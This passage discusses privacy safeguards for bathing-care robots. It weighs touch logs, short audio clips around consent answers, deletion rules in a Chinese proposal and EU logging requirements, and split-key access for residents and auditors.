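A touch log reveals when someone washes, who helps them, which parts of their body hurt and how often they refuse. Adding sound or video would make disputes much easier to settle, but would also create recordings of naked people in their bathrooms. An intruder could publish the recordings, and a relative could use them to watch a resident who never agreed to be watched. The robot's identifier makes the data more sensitive because it can link a log to a household.

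The Chinese proposal would require companies to get informed consent to handle personal data, encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set time limits, and irreversibly erase everything when a robot is scrapped. Deletion protects residents, but it can also destroy evidence. If a woman takes two months to tell her daughter about an unwanted touch, the record may be gone by then.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record their software's safety-related decisions. Makers must keep these records for one year and may use them only to prove conformity to the authorities. If touch decisions count as safety-related, the records would cover most late complaints, but makers would also have to keep a year of data about someone's body.

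If the proposal's "automatic safeguards in private settings" switch off the microphone in the bathroom, the robot will be unable to hear "stop" and will leave no recording of the most intimate touches. The standard would have to separate sensing from storage, so that the robot could listen throughout a bath without keeping the sound.

A robot could keep the written log and only a few seconds of sound around each answer. Five seconds for each of 20 requests a day comes to 100 seconds, compared with 86,400 for continuous recording. An auditor could then hear whether the resident said "now" or "not now" without listening to the rest of her bath. The robot could encrypt the clips, store them in her home, and delete them after a few months unless somebody complained.

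Splitting the key to those clips between the resident and an independent auditor would prevent either from opening them alone, and a court or guardian could act for her if she could not. If only the maker held the key, she would depend on the company she is accusing. Nobody could investigate if she were the only holder and had dementia or was afraid of the person who controls the robot. She should also be able to refuse all sound recording and still have the robot wash her, even though a later complaint would then be harder to prove.
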